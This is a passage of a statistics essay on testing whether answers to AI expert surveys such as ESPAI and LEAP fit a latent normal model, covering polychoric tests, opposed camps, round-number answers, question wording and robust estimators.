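| Less valuable | 57 (54.9) | 26 (31.1) | 17 (14.0) |
| As valuable | 26 (31.1) | 48 (37.8) | 26 (31.1) |
| More valuable | 17 (14.0) | 26 (31.1) | 57 (54.9) |

On each question, one third of the panel lies below the first threshold and two thirds below the second, so the two-step thresholds are −0.43 and 0.43. The best-fitting correlation is 0.50, which gives an X² of 7.6 and a G² of 7.5, both just below the 5% limit of 7.81. The largest discrepancy is in the middle cell, which holds 48 people when the fitted model gives an expected count of 38. This could be because some people tick the middle answer whatever the question is, but we can't rule out chance at the 5% level.

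### Reading a published result

Harshvardhan and Ranjan show their software's output for two questions with five answers each and 500 respondents. The polychoric correlation is 0.4399. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 22.2181 with 15 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.1022. So if the normal model were true, about 10% of samples would fit at least this badly. The software therefore prints "no evidence against bivariate normality" at the 5% level.

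A second printout for the same data contains two easily confused p-values. The first, "< 0.001", comes from a test of whether the correlation is zero, so it shows that the two answers are related but has no bearing on normality. The normality result appears lower down, as 22.22 on 15 degrees of freedom with p = 0.102. This printout gives the correlation as 0.4406 instead of 0.4399, a trivial difference given the 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.52.

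If the test doesn't reject normality, the software automatically reports the polychoric correlation. Otherwise it reports Kendall's tau, which compares respondents two at a time and counts how often the one with the higher answer on the first question also has the higher answer on the second. Harshvardhan and Ranjan warn that failing to reject normality doesn't establish it, particularly in small samples. This is a serious weakness of the automatic rule, because it makes the choice of correlation depend heavily on how many people answered.

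### Why two-step estimates complicate the test

The limits in the degrees-of-freedom table assume one-step estimates, which fit the whole table of answers as closely as the model allows. Two-step thresholds match each question's totals exactly but may fit the individual cells slightly less well. In theory, this changes how large X² and G² tend to be when the model is true. A chi-square variable with 15 degrees of freedom is the sum of 15 squared normal variables with equal weights. Maydeu-Olivares proves that two-step estimates make the weights unequal, even in very large samples, so the usual limits are not strictly correct.

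He also constructed a statistic, W, that does follow a chi-square distribution in large samples. It accounts for how much the gap in each cell varies under two-step estimation and how the gaps vary together. He then simulated 1,000 tables of each size from a normal model with r = 0.3 and five answers per question. A correct test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of them.

| Respondents | Rejected by W | Rejected by X² | Rejected by G² |
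|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.3% | 4.5% | 4.8% |

W and X² are almost indistinguishable, so the theoretical problem has little practical effect. Maydeu-Olivares recommends X² because it is simpler. A later version of the work, *Testing Categorized Bivariate Normality With Two-Stage Polychoric Correlation Estimates*, examines Mₙ, another statistic that is valid for two-step estimates.

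The choice between X² and G² matters more. Maydeu-Olivares calls G² conservative in small samples, which would normally mean that it rejects too rarely, but in his results it rejects nearly twice as often as it should. Empty cells are a likely reason. The observed counts O and expected counts E have the same total, so G² equals twice the sum over cells of O ln(O/E) − O + E. An empty cell therefore adds 2E to G² but only E to X².

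The difference shows up in an example with 61 people who compared the tastes of Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi. For one pair of comparisons, X² is 16.5 (p = 0.35) and G² is 21.3 (p = 0.13). Neither rejects normality, but with a slightly worse fit, one could have rejected it while the other did not.

### Small and large samples

AI surveys easily produce nearly empty cells. In 2022, only 2% of the 263 respondents to the safety-research question, about five people, wanted "much less" priority for safety research. A second question with five answers would divide those five people among five cells. Merging "much less" with "less" would help, and it is legitimate because it only removes one threshold from the model. It would also reduce the degrees of freedom from 15 to 11. As with the choice of c for date questions, the analyst should decide on any merging before looking at the answers.

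Even without empty cells, the test is unlikely to detect a misfit with a small panel. If the shares in the invented table of 300 were the true shares for the whole field, the test would reject normality in about 23% of samples of 100 researchers and 62% of samples of 300. It would need samples of about 430 to reject normality 80% of the time.

In large samples, by contrast, the test can reject normality even when the model fits closely. With 3,000 respondents and the same shares, X² would be 76 and the test would reject normality decisively, although the fitted correlation would still be 0.50 and the worst cell would be off by only 3.4 percentage points. Muthen and Hofacker give a real example, Francis Galton's records of whether 5,008 children, parents and grandparents had light or dark eyes. The test statistic is 11.4, far above the 1% limit of 6.6 for one degree of freedom, yet no cell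 differs from its expected count by more than 27 people, or about half a percentage point.

A report should therefore give the p-value together with the largest gaps between observed and expected shares. A researcher who wants to know whether concern about one risk goes with concern about another can probably ignore a gap of half a percentage point. A gap of 10 points in the middle cell would need explaining whatever the sample size.

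### Testing many pairs at once

A survey with eight questions has 28 pairs of questions. If the normal model were true for all of them, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 1.4 false rejections on average. Each question also appears in seven pairs, so one unusual question can cause several rejections.

Muthen and Hofacker found this pattern in American survey answers from 1973 to 1975 about when abortion should be legal. The 3,921 respondents answered six yes-or-no questions, which form 20 sets of three. Four sets failed the test at the 5% level, and all four included the question about pregnancy after rape. The fit was poorest for people who opposed legal abortion even in that case, and Muthen and Hofacker suggest these people may be a distinct group. So which questions the rejections have in common can be more informative than the number of rejections.

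A simple precaution is to divide the 5% level by the number of tests. With 28 pairs, we would reject normality for a pair only if its p-value were below 0.0018, which keeps the chance of any false rejection below 5%. But this makes each test less sensitive, and it leaves open what to conclude if some pairs pass and others fail.

Maydeu-Olivares (2006), in *Limited Information Estimation and Testing of Discretized Multivariate Normal Structural Models*, tests all pairs of questions together. The test statistic is the sum of the squared gaps between observed and expected shares over every cell of every pair, multiplied by the number of respondents. It doesn't follow a chi-square distribution, so one version rescales it to match a chi-square's mean, and another adjusts it to match both the mean and the variance.

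He applied it to an optimism questionnaire completed by 389 people, with eight questions and five answer options for each. Separate tests had rejected normality for 15 of the 28 pairs at the 1% level, where we would expect fewer than one rejection if every pair were normal. The joint test has 15 degrees of freedom for each pair, or 420 in total. The rescaled statistic was 1,071, which clearly rejects normality for the questionnaire as a whole.

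His simulations used 12 questions with three answers each. With normal opinions and 200 respondents, the mean-only version rejected 9.4% of samples at the 5% level, and the other version rejected 2.4%. With 1,000 respondents, they rejected 8.0% and 4.8%, so only the second version came close to 5%, and only in the larger samples. He then replaced the normal distribution with a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which has slightly heavier tails. The more accurate version detected this in 3% of samples of 200 and 58% of samples of 1,000. Both versions always detected a t distribution with extremely heavy tails.

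In *Pernicious Polychorics* (2019), Foldnes and Grønneberg avoid the chi-square approximation by using a parametric bootstrap, which finds out by simulation how a statistic behaves. The code in *R/bootTest.R* first estimates the thresholds and all the polychoric correlations, and calculates a measure of misfit. It then simulates 1,000 sets of normally distributed opinions with the same correlations and number of respondents, cuts them at the estimated thresholds, and recalculates the misfit each time. The p-value is the share of simulated surveys that fit worse than the real one, so it is 0.02 if 20 of the 1,000 do.

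Foldnes and Grønneberg found that, with ten or more questions and realistic sample sizes, the bootstrap kept false rejections closer to the intended rate than Maydeu-Olivares's joint test did, and detected non-normal opinions more often. The code doesn't accept questions with only two answers. It also stops if the misfit calculation fails in more than half of the simulated surveys, which could happen when some answers are very rare.

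ESPAI's design makes it difficult to test many questions jointly. If ten questions each went independently to a random half of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, only about three people would receive all ten. Joint tests would work better on questions that everyone in one subsample receives.

### Stretching the opinion scale

Suppose we stretch the scale on which researchers judge value, so that differences at the top become larger and differences at the bottom become smaller. If we shift the thresholds to match, every respondent gives the same answer as before. The table, its polychoric correlation and its p-value therefore stay the same, even though the opinions may no longer follow a bell curve.

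We can always stretch the scale of a single opinion so that it follows a bell curve. To do this, we could rank all researchers from lowest to highest, take the share ranked below each person, and convert it with Φ⁻¹. We can make each of two opinions normal in this way, but we can't then also choose how they vary together. Statisticians call the relationship that remains the copula. The polychoric test checks whether the copula is that of a joint normal distribution. *Discnorm*, the guide to Foldnes and Grønneberg's software, describes the assumption in the same terms and explains that analysts whose data pass the test can then specify other shapes for the individual opinions.

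The Carlson-Parkin method also requires opinions to be normal on the particular scale where "less" ends at −d and "more" begins at +d. In the panel that split 10/20/70 between "less", "same" and "more", this assumption gave a mean of 2.39d. If the scale is stretched so that each step of one standard deviation on the normal scale is 1.65 times as long as the step below it, opinions have a long upper tail, with a few people wanting very large increases. The same split then implies a mean of 4.0d. If each step is instead shorter than the one below it by the same factor, the long tail is at the bottom and the mean is 1.6d.

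All three versions produce exactly the same table, whatever second question we pair with this panel. A p-value of 0.9 on the polychoric test would therefore give no reason to prefer 2.39d to 1.6d or 4.0d.

A rejection doesn't prove that either opinion is non-normal, because two opinions can each be normal without being jointly normal. Suppose half of all researchers think a problem is more valuable to work on the harder it is, and the other half think it is less valuable the harder it is. If perceived difficulty X is standard normal, and perceived value Y equals X for the first half and −X for the second, then both opinions are normally distributed. With 300 people and equal shares for the three answers to each question, the four corner cells would hold 50 people each, the centre would hold 100, and the other four would be empty. The best-fitting normal model has r = 0 and expects about 33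 people in every cell. The test would strongly reject this model, even though a separate Carlson-Parkin calculation for either question could still be correct.

Researchers have overlooked this distinction in simulations too. Harshvardhan and Ranjan cite Flora and Curran (2004) as evidence that polychoric correlations are robust to moderately skewed opinions. *Notes on three VM-based simulation studies for ordinal SEM* (2019) re-examines that study and two others. All three generated skewed data by transforming normal variables, and cutting the result into categories was equivalent to cutting the original normal variables at different points. The simulations changed the shape of each opinion's distribution but not the copula, so they could hardly have revealed a problem with the copula.

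When the copula is not normal, the polychoric correlation can be wrong. *Pernicious Polychorics* reports biased correlations and standard errors, and finds that the size of the bias depends strongly on where the thresholds lie. Harshvardhan and Ranjan found errors of only about 0.01 for several non-normal distributions, but up to 0.10 when they mixed two normal groups with different averages and spreads. An analyst whose table fails the test can try another joint distribution, such as the skew-normal or the mixture of normals in *Bivariate Distributions Underlying Responses to Ordinal Variables*.

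The test also can't detect some differences in how people use the answers. Suppose researchers' opinions on two questions are unrelated, but some people tick "more" readily on both and others rarely do. If these personal tendencies act as normally distributed shifts with a quarter of the variance of the opinions, the latent variables are still jointly normal. The model would fit the table perfectly and give a correlation of 0.2, due entirely to differences in how people use the word "more".

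### Running the test on AI surveys

Nobody seems to have published a polychoric normality test on an AI expert survey, and the published shares aren't enough to run one, because the test needs each person's answers to both questions. In 2022, for example, 27% of respondents thought work on Russell's problem was more valuable than work on other problems, and 57% thought the problem was harder. The share who gave both answers could be anywhere from 0% to 27%.

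The best candidates in ESPAI are the questions that follow Russell's argument, because the same respondents see them together. The questions about value and difficulty have five answers each, so they would give a 5 × 5 table with 15 degrees of freedom. Adamczewski has already reanalysed individual answers to the date questions in the 2023 survey.

The safety-research question and the question about the preferred pace of progress would also make an interesting pair, if enough people answered both. If about 700 people did, as in the earlier example from 2023, the test would detect the misfit in the invented 3 × 3 table about 95% of the time.

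Free packages for R, a programming language for statistics, can do all of this. The `polychor` function in `polycor` estimates the correlation, with a setting that switches from two-step to one-step estimation. Harshvardhan and Ranjan's `smartcor` adds the printed test and also has a Python version. The `bootTest` function in `discnorm` runs the bootstrap test. Foldnes and Grønneberg updated that package in June 2026 (*Package {discnorm}*, 2026).

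In Saeri and colleagues' open data on 24 AI risks, experts gave probabilities for five levels of harm instead of choosing one level. To run the test, an analyst could take the level each expert thought most likely and cross-tabulate these levels for two risks. This would discard much of what the experts said and would spread at most 272 people over 25 cells. The 24 risks form 276 pairs, so testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 14 false rejections even if the normal model were true for every pair.

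## Where AI experts' answers break the model

A failed test shows that the normal model doesn't fit, but not why. Sometimes opinions lie along one scale, as the model assumes, but don't form a bell curve on it. Using another distribution can then fix the estimate. In other cases, respondents understand the question in different ways, or an analyst treats their answers as replies to a question they weren't asked. Changing the distribution can't fix these problems, and the answers may still fit a bell curve very well.

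### Opposed camps

Opinions about AI would not follow a bell curve if researchers formed two opposed camps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes two worldviews that sound like such camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements about AI risk on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

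Field found the worldviews by grouping statements rather than people. A network diagram links two statements if their answers have a correlation of at least 0.25 that chance is unlikely to explain. People who agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who agreed that AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation tended to agree that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Field doesn't report how many people held each worldview.

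A single normally distributed attitude, running from relaxed to worried, could produce the same links. If this attitude has a correlation of 0.5 with the answers to each statement, and nothing else connects the answers, the answers to any two statements from the same worldview have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The published shares also suggest considerable overlap. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These shares add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with a typical statement from each worldview. The standard deviations of the nine ratings run from 1.03 to 1.32 points. An even spread over the five answers would give 1.41, and an even split between the two extremes would give 2. Answers were therefore not concentrated at the extremes,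 although two groups centered on "disagree" and "agree" could have produced the same figures.

AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But all nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Profession accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in answers to this statement.

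The Carlson-Parkin method can go badly wrong if experts fall into camps. In an invented panel, half the experts have opinions centred on −1.5 and half on +1.5, with a standard deviation of 1 within each camp. "Less" ends at −0.5 and "more" begins at +0.5. The share answering "less" is the average of Φ(1) and Φ(−2), or 43.2%. The same share answer "more", and 13.6% answer "same". So a is −0.171, b is 0.171, and the method estimates the standard deviation as 1/0.342, or 2.9. The true value is √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.8.

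The estimated spread is about 60% too large because a normal curve must be very wide to have so few people near its centre. The fitted curve puts 20% of the panel above +2.5, but the real figure is 8%. The analyst can't detect this error from the quality of the fit, because a normal curve can always match three shares exactly.

With camps of equal size, the mean is at least correct. If 70% of the experts belong to the lower camp, the mean is wrong too:

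| Size of lower and upper camp | Less / same / more | True mean and standard deviation | Carlson-Parkin mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 43.2 / 13.6 / 43.2 | 0, 1.8 | 0, 2.9 |
| 70% and 30% | 59.6 / 13.6 / 26.8 | −0.60, 1.7 | −1.15, 2.7 |

The answers to ESPAI's question about the preferred pace of progress could come from camps like these. Portfolio reports a 34/29/34 split for 2024, which, rescaled to 100%, gives a standard deviation of 2.6d under the normal model. But two camps centred about 1.5d on either side of zero, each with a standard deviation of d, would produce the same shares, and the standard deviation of the whole field would then be only 1.8d.

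Printed bounds would help reveal the camps. If the form in the 50/50 example had bounds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, z would rise by 0.50, then 0.34, then 0.50 between successive bounds, so the line would be flatter in the middle, where there are few people. The chi-square test would still need about 640 respondents to detect this 80% of the time.

When experts split into two camps, the centre of a two-way table is emptier than a normal model predicts. Suppose the same experts form the same two camps on a second question, and within each camp, people's opinions on one question are unrelated to their opinions on the other. Out of 300 people, about 6 would choose the middle answer to both questions, while the best-fitting normal model predicts about 12. The polychoric correlation would be 0.89, although the true correlation between the two opinions is 0.69. A sample of about 460 people would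 be needed to detect this misfit 80% of the time.

However, answers can have two peaks even when respondents don't fall into two camps. Adamczewski calls opinion on full automation of labour extremely polarised because the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and 100%. But his figures for the same question suggest that the clusters may arise because the spread between respondents is much wider than the typical respondent's own uncertainty. For the typical respondent, the chance of full automation rises from 10% to 90% between 40 and 100 years from now. Across respondents, the time until that chance reaches 50% ranges from 20 years at the 15th percentile to 200 at the 85th.

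Suppose the 50% dates follow a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale with that spread, and every respondent is as confident as the typical one. At the median date of 70 years, about 34% of respondents would then give a probability below 10%, another 34% would give one above 90%, and only 17% would give one between 25% and 75%. The probabilities would form two clusters because the respondents are confident, even though their dates lie along one continuous range. Working with the dates on that scale instead of the probabilities would give a single bell curve.

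### Round numbers

ESPAI respondents strongly prefer round numbers. Adamczewski gives the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of the probabilities that people assigned to HLMI and to full automation of labour, at three dates each. Sixteen of these 18 figures are multiples of five. If people used all whole percentages equally often, about four would be. 50% is both the 85th percentile for HLMI within ten years and the median for HLMI within 40 years. On human extinction, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% or 10% for every version of the question in 2022 and 2023.

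Answers also cluster at zero. The median answer for full automation within ten years was 0%, so at least half of the respondents gave 0% or a number that rounds to it. An answer of 0% has no finite value on the log-odds scale, so we have to substitute a small number, and the result depends on which one we choose. In an example from Adamczewski, averaging forecasts of 1% and 10% on that scale gives about 3.2%. If the lower forecast is 0.1% instead, the average falls to 1.0%.

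Heaps do the most damage when a bound falls on one. In the 2024 extinction answers, 49% of researchers were below 10% and 74% were below 25%, so anything up to 25% of them could have answered exactly 10%. Suppose 15% did. The log-odds fit then depends on which side of the bound we put them:

| Where the people at exactly 10% count | Share below the bound | Fitted median | Fitted standard deviation, in log-odds |
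|---|---|---|---|
| All above | 49% | 10.4% | 1.6 |
| Half above, half below | 56.5% | 7.1% | 2.3 |
| All below | 64% | 2.7% | 3.9 |

The true median in this invented example is exactly 10%. The fitted median falls to about a quarter of that only because "at least 10%" has become "more than 10%". In the example, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, but only 36% gave more. The two phrases are easy to mix up. Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 extinction shares of 41% to 51% as "at least" 10% in one place and "greater than" 10% in another.

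*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits such a heap in half. It presents the first results from LEAP, a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute runs with 339 experts. It reports that 23% of experts expected AI systems to score at least 90% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. This figure is the average of the share forecasting 90% or more and the share forecasting more than 90%, so it counts half of the people who answered exactly 90%. That is a reasonable compromise if people round up to 90% as often as they round down, but publishing both shares would also have shown how many experts answered exactly 90%.

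Answer bands have the same problem because survey designers like round numbers too. ESPAI's question about the intelligence explosion has bands of 0–20% and 21–40%, so a researcher who thinks 20% belongs in the lower band. Its question about AI explaining its own choices has bands of "below 10%" and "10–40%", so 10% belongs in the upper one. Bounds at less popular values, such as 7% and 17%, would avoid this.

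### "Never", "already exists" and "don't know"

Some answers have no position on the scale. In the Cybernews poll from an earlier section, 22.3% of AI researchers said that AGI already exists and 3.9% thought it impossible. If we keep everyone, count "impossible" as later than any date, and assume that answers are spread evenly within each band, the median is 2.5 years after the poll. Leaving out those who said "impossible" lowers it to 2.2 years. Leaving out those who said "already exists" raises it to 4.3 years, because it then covers only researchers who don't think AGI exists yet.

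If fewer than half of respondents answer "never", the median can be calculated without assigning "never" a number of years, but the mean can't. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents were asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI. The median answer was 20 years, but Adamczewski reports a mean of 1,310. About 850 people answered this version of the question, so a single reply of a million years would account for most of that mean. For full automation, the mean was 784,000 years. Some respondents may have typed an enormous number to mean "never".

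A survey can avoid the problem by asking whether the event will happen before asking when. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) did this for AGI in a later round of LEAP. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then for the year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065.

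Quoting 2050 alone ignores the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. For someone who held both median views, the overall chance by 2050 would be 80% of 50%, or 40%, and it wouldn't reach 50% until around 2058.

"Never" is a refusal when the question is about preferences. Field asked when we should build AGI and ordered the answers from "never" to "as fast as possible" before correlating them with the other ratings. This order is sensible for a correlation, since people who want no AGI want it less than people who want it later. But a normal curve fitted to these answers would treat "never" as a long delay. It would be better to report the share who said "never" separately and fit the curve to everyone else.

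"Don't know" is harder to handle when the form doesn't offer it, because people without an opinion may tick the middle answer. Suppose that, among panel members with an opinion, 30% answer "less", 20% "same" and 50% "more". The Carlson-Parkin mean is 1.0d and the standard deviation is 3.8d. If a fifth of the panel has no opinion and ticks "same", the shares become 24%, 36% and 40%. The mean then falls to 0.47d and the standard deviation to 2.1d, which makes the panel look more moderate and more in agreement than the members with an opinion are.

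Experts who tick the middle answer to every question fill the centre of the two-way table, which opposed camps would leave too empty for the model. A panel with both problems could therefore pass the polychoric test.

### Two wordings of the same question

The largest errors in AI surveys come from the questions. In the 2024 ESPAI, according to Portfolio, researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, but a 50% chance of all occupations being automated only by 2098. It is hard to see how machines could outperform people at every task for 56 years while some occupation still could not be automated.

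Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and say they don't know what causes it. The two sets of questions differ in more than the definition. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated. They may well give a later date for all occupations because they have just thought of the hardest case.

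The change of wording moved the median by 1.3 standard deviations of expert opinion. In the 2023 answers that Adamczewski reports, the median time until a 50% chance was 20 years when the question asked about HLMI and 70 years when it asked about all occupations, a factor of 3.5. The 15th and 85th percentiles for HLMI were 7 and 50 years, so one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 2.6. The HLMI date in the combined forecast moved by only five years between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

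Asking for probabilities instead of years has an effect of similar size. For retail salespeople, about 85% of those asked for a year put the 50% chance of automation in 2043 or earlier. Among those asked for a probability, the median answer for 2043 was 50%. The difference between the 85th percentile and the median is about one standard deviation. For HLMI, the median respondent asked for a year put the 50% point 20 years away, but the median respondent asked for the probability within 20 years gave 30%.

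A better-fitting distribution wouldn't help, because even perfect curves for the answers about tasks and the answers about occupations would have different centres. Pooling the two sets of answers wouldn't reveal the problem either. A mixture of two equal normal curves has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. These centres are 1.3 apart, so the pooled answers would look like a single bell curve about 20% wider than each original, and an analyst would mistake the extra width for disagreement.

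Adamczewski nevertheless recommends combining the two sets of answers for a headline figure, because readers will remember only one number. He found seven articles that cited either date from the 2023 survey, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He concedes that purists might call expert opinion on the question "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. That description seems more accurate for the 56-year gap, because respondents were randomly assigned to the wordings, so a difference of belief between the groups can't explain it.

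### The LEAP scenarios

The first round of LEAP described three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would be closest to the slow one.

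The survey, however, asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panellists will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure should both answer 30%.

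In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal distinguishes three questions. We could ask an expert how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, or what share of the panel will choose it. In titotal's example, an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel would have a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if progress had been rapid and a 20% chance if it had not. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%.

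The best answer to the question about shares also depends on how the organisers score it. Suppose the same expert expects 90% of the panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. If the organisers use the squared error, as titotal says LEAP does, the expert should give the probability-weighted average, 36%. If they used the absolute error, the expert should say 20%, the more likely of the two results.

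We can learn little about the experts' beliefs from the published figure. If they all expected the panel to split 90% or 20% in this way, an average answer of 23% would mean they gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If they expected a unanimous and correct panel, the same average would mean a 23% chance. Some respondents probably misread the question. Titotal mentions a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) who admitted doing so.

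The Carlson-Parkin formulas would not reliably measure disagreement if an analyst treated 28% slow, 49% moderate and 23% rapid as the shares of a three-way question. They would give a standard deviation of 1.5d, but the experts' answers would produce exactly the same figures if every expert expected the panel to be unanimous in 2030 and gave its verdict a 28% chance of being slow, 49% of being moderate and 23% of being rapid.

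Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. An expert who expects less than this still has to choose "slow", and Bouchard suspects that setting the lowest option this high pushes answers upwards. As evidence that wording can greatly change answers, Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percent, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events.

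One of the report's authors replied under Bouchard's post that the extinction result reflects how especially hard it is to measure very small probabilities. The author added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true, and that a fuller set of scenarios would have made the survey more tiring and the answers worse. The author defended reporting the results as probabilities, arguing that the panel's later verdict can stand in for the truth, but promised to add that the probabilities referred to the best match among the three scenarios.

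The institute's main argument for asking about the panel is that it can score the answers. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count how many panellists said it was. Ezra Karger, another of the authors, told titotal that the question also separates a stubborn expert's own view from what the expert thinks others will say. He added that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so the error has little effect on them. Titotal accepts that point, but considers this one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole and the one readers are most likely to quote.

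By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The corrected sentence is true, but readers can't work out from it the probability that many of them wanted. Titotal suggests asking experts for that probability directly and adding separate questions about the panel, which the institute can score.

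The later AGI question partly solves this problem, because it asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree. The answer is therefore a probability, but an expert who distrusts the panel's judgement might still give a number that differs from their own belief about AGI.

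## What to use when the latent normal model fails

A poor fit doesn't by itself mean that an estimate is far off. In early simulations, as Harshvardhan and Ranjan summarise them, Flora and Curran (2004) found that estimates of the polychoric correlation had little bias when opinions had skewness below about 1 and excess kurtosis below about 2, and were too high beyond that. (Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is and excess kurtosis how heavy its tails are. Both are zero for a normal distribution.) But according to *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* (Welz, Mair and Alfons, 2024), later simulations by Grønneberg and Foldnes found that the estimates were much more sensitive to non-normality, with possibly large biases.

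Both results can be right because the simulations changed different things. The early ones produced skewed opinions by stretching normally distributed ones. As the section on the polychoric test explained, stretching doesn't change anyone's category answers, so the estimate stays the same and only the correlation that researchers compare it with changes.

For example, if two opinions are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5 and we replace each opinion x with e^(0.25x), the stretched opinions have a skewness of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.49. If we use eˣ instead, the skewness is 6.2 and the correlation is 0.38. The polychoric correlation is 0.50 in both cases, so it differs from the correlation of the stretched opinions by 0.01 with moderate skewness and 0.12 with extreme skewness. These differences are errors only if we care about the stretched scale, and opinions about AI rarely have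 a natural scale.

The later simulations kept each opinion normal and changed the copula. Suppose a third of researchers each hold the same position on both of two questions, while for the other two thirds, the two positions are unrelated. The true correlation is 0.33. If we split both questions at the median, a third of all researchers are in the higher half on both, and the normal model estimates a correlation of 0.50 from that share.

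The size of the error varies a lot. Welz and colleagues simulated 1,000 respondents whose opinions followed a Clayton copula, which makes people's two opinions match more closely at the low end of the scale than at the high end. The ordinary polychoric estimate was clearly biased when the true correlation was 0.9, but its typical error was only about 0.025 when the true correlation was 0.3.

### A minority of careless or unusual answers

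Some respondents tick boxes without reading the question, and others misread it. Their answers can fall in cells of a two-way table that should be almost empty, and even a few such answers can change the polychoric correlation substantially.

Maximum likelihood, the usual method, adjusts the thresholds and the correlation until the cells' pulls on the fit balance. Each cell pulls with a strength of O/E, the number of people in it divided by the number the model predicts. If the model predicts one person and the cell contains 40, the cell pulls 40 times as strongly as it would in a perfect fit.

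Welz and colleagues cap this ratio and recommend a cap of 1.6. In effect, each person in a cell above the cap counts as 1.6/(O/E) of a person, so the 40 people in the example count as 0.04 each. People in all other cells keep their full weight, including those in cells with fewer people than predicted. If no cell exceeds the cap, the result is the same as with maximum likelihood.

They tested this on 1,000 simulated respondents, with five answer options per question and a true correlation of 0.5. A fixed share of respondents instead gave mostly high answers to the first question and low answers to the second. With no such respondents, both methods were within 0.01 of the true correlation on average.

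| Share of atypical respondents | Average error, maximum likelihood | Average error, robust estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| 5% | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| 10% | −0.40 | −0.03 |
| 15% | −0.55 | −0.04 |
| 20% | −0.67 | −0.06 |

When 15% of people gave atypical answers, maximum likelihood already gave a correlation with the wrong sign. When only 1% did, or ten people, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value just 53% of the time. This test is harsh because all the atypical answers contradict the true relationship in the same way. In a second simulation, where atypical answers could fall anywhere in the table, maximum likelihood was still noticeably biased, but the robust estimator was almost unaffected.

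The method also made a large difference to estimates from real data, in which 725 Americans rated how well various adjectives described them. For "envious" and "not envious", the maximum-likelihood correlation was −0.62 and the robust one −0.93. The cells with more people than the model predicted were mostly those where people accepted both descriptions or rejected both.

For opposite adjectives, it's reasonable to treat such answers as mistakes. In AI surveys, we can seldom be so sure. A researcher who considers Russell's problem very valuable to work on but much easier than other problems may have thought about it carefully, and the estimator would still discount that answer as if it were careless. Analysts who use the method should therefore list the cells it discounted and the number of people in them.

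The method assumes that the normal model describes more than half of the respondents, and that the rest provide no information about the correlation of interest. It therefore suits a panel with a few careless respondents better than one split into two large camps. It also needs plenty of data. In the "envious" example, the standard errors of the two middle thresholds for "not envious" rose from about 0.04 to about 0.2, equivalent to discarding some 95% of the sample. In small panels, chance alone can also trigger the cap. If the model predicts 0.5 respondents in a cell, a single respondent there makes the ratio of observed to predicted counts 2.

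### Another shape for the opinions

If all respondents answered carefully but their opinions don't follow a bell curve, we can use a different curve in the Carlson-Parkin calculation. The table shows the results for ESPAI's 2022 question about the priority of safety research, where 11% answered "less", 20% "about the same" and 69% "more" after merging. The last column gives the share of researchers who leaned towards a higher priority, including those whose preferred increase was too small to report. The last two rows stretch the scale as in the section on the polychoric test, so that neighbouring steps of one standard deviation differ in length by a factor of 1.65.

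| Assumed shape | Mean | Leaning towards a higher priority |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3d | 80% |
| Logistic | 2.2d | 81% |
| t, four degrees of freedom | 2.1d | 81% |
| Flat | 2.9d | 79% |
| Skewed, long upper tail | 3.9d | 79% |
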